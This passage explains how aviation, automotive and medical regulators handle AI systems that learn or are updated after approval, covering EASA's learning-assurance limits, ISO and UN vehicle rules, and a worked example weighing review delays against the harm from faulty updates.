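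Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Aircraft

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out how to include the Act's requirements in aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, covers the section of the Act that contains Article 15, so the new rules must account for feedback loops. Article 43 is in a different section, and its exception for changes determined in advance doesn't automatically carry over.

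The technical basis is the second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper*, which covers AI that assists people or teams up with them. It deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and sets first objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for later.

This scope depends on how a model learns, not when, so it doesn't settle whether a model may learn in flight. But such a model would have difficulty meeting EASA's central requirement, "learning assurance". The applicant has to show that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on unseen data, which is hard to show for learning that hasn't happened yet.

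EASA also limits the tasks it will initially accept. Aviation engineers rank components from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A component that learned from labelled data can be ranked C at most, and one that learned from unlabelled data D at most. Designers can sometimes assign a lower level to parts that back each other up, but EASA doesn't allow this within machine-learning components. This is much stricter than BMW's framework, where three mediocre sensors could together meet a demanding target.

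EASA intends to reconsider these limits once it has more experience. This could become circular, since nobody gains experience with a use the rules exclude. EASA addresses this by starting with less critical tasks, but a good record in suggesting radio frequencies to pilots would be weak evidence about a system that lands the aircraft.

The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, has a similar scope. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning and generative AI will follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a draft third issue of the Concept Paper, EASA adds reinforcement learning and systems with more autonomy, including some that operate without a human user present. Neither addition necessarily involves learning in flight, because a system can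 learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay fixed.

### Cars

Burton and colleagues (2026) report that current safety standards do not recommend online learning. The release process in ISO 21448, the standard with the four areas of known and unknown scenarios, helps to explain why. Developers collect evidence about a design and then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. If the car later changes its own detector, that decision no longer applies to the car on the road.

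The standards call for manufacturers to keep learning after release. ISO 21448 requires them to plan before release how they will monitor their vehicles, and to evaluate and resolve new hazards that appear in use. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, extends this to trained models. Under it, the manufacturer checks during operation whether the assumptions behind its safety argument still hold, and tests a retrained model before releasing it. Both documents are compatible with updating vehicles already in use through new versions that people have a chance to stop if they are bad.

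In countries that apply UN vehicle rules, an authority approves a type of car before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to have a process for managing software updates and to establish whether each update affects an approved function. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval before the manufacturer releases the update. This is practical for a few updates a year, but not for a fleet whose cars each retrain every night. Somebody would have to decide for every new version whether the original approval still covered it.

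The United States has no such approval at the federal level. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Waymo therefore didn't need the agency's permission to release the update that introduced the school bus fault in August 2025, or to send out its correction, which allowed it to respond within weeks.

### What a delay costs

Developers and doctors object that reviewing every change delays improvements. Surgeons warn in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026), a white paper from a professional society, that patients could wait longer for better software if manufacturers lack well-designed change plans. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* makes a similar point about China and Japan, whose regulators tend to approve locked versions. Approving a locked version gives certainty about the product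 on sale, but a company that wants to improve it may face a lengthy new application.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and what it prevents. Suppose that 19 out of 20 updates to a scan reader work as intended, and each of these prevents 20 missed diagnoses a month. The other causes 200 additional missed diagnoses a month for the six months it takes somebody to notice. Without a review, bad updates cause an average of 60 missed diagnoses per update released. A five-month review that catches every bad update would prevent these, but delaying the good updates would lead to an average of 95 missed diagnoses per update. If the same review took one month, the delay would lead to only 19, and the review would clearly be worthwhile.

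If a bad update stays unnoticed for a year, the average number of missed diagnoses rises to 120, and even the five-month review is better than none. Regulators therefore have more reason to insist on a review when errors take longer to discover. A hospital may not discover a missed cancer for years, whereas video may reveal that a car drove past a school bus the same day it happens.

A change plan is meant to keep the tests but avoid the wait. However, the manufacturer has to foresee the change. If a system that reads scans performs poorly on a known group of patients, the company can plan to retrain it when it has more scans from that group. The company can't easily plan to correct a fault that nobody has imagined, and delays in correcting such faults may do the most harm. A plan therefore works better for epistemic uncertainty that the company already knows about than for ontological uncertainty.

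Critics also question the evidence behind the original approvals. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), very few devices have been tested in trials that measured whether patients did better, although the count relies on public records and may miss companies' unpublished studies. A plan that requires each new version to be as good as the authorised one carries over any flaws in the original evidence. If the first version detected a disease accurately but didn't improve anyone's treatment, later versions could pass every test without improving treatment either.

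This criticism suggests that a manufacturer should collect data on patients' outcomes after release and include them in the tests for later versions. The FDA could ask for this when it reviews a plan, before the manufacturer has made any of the changes. The criticism doesn't justify leaving the first version unchanged, because that version has the same weak evidence behind it.
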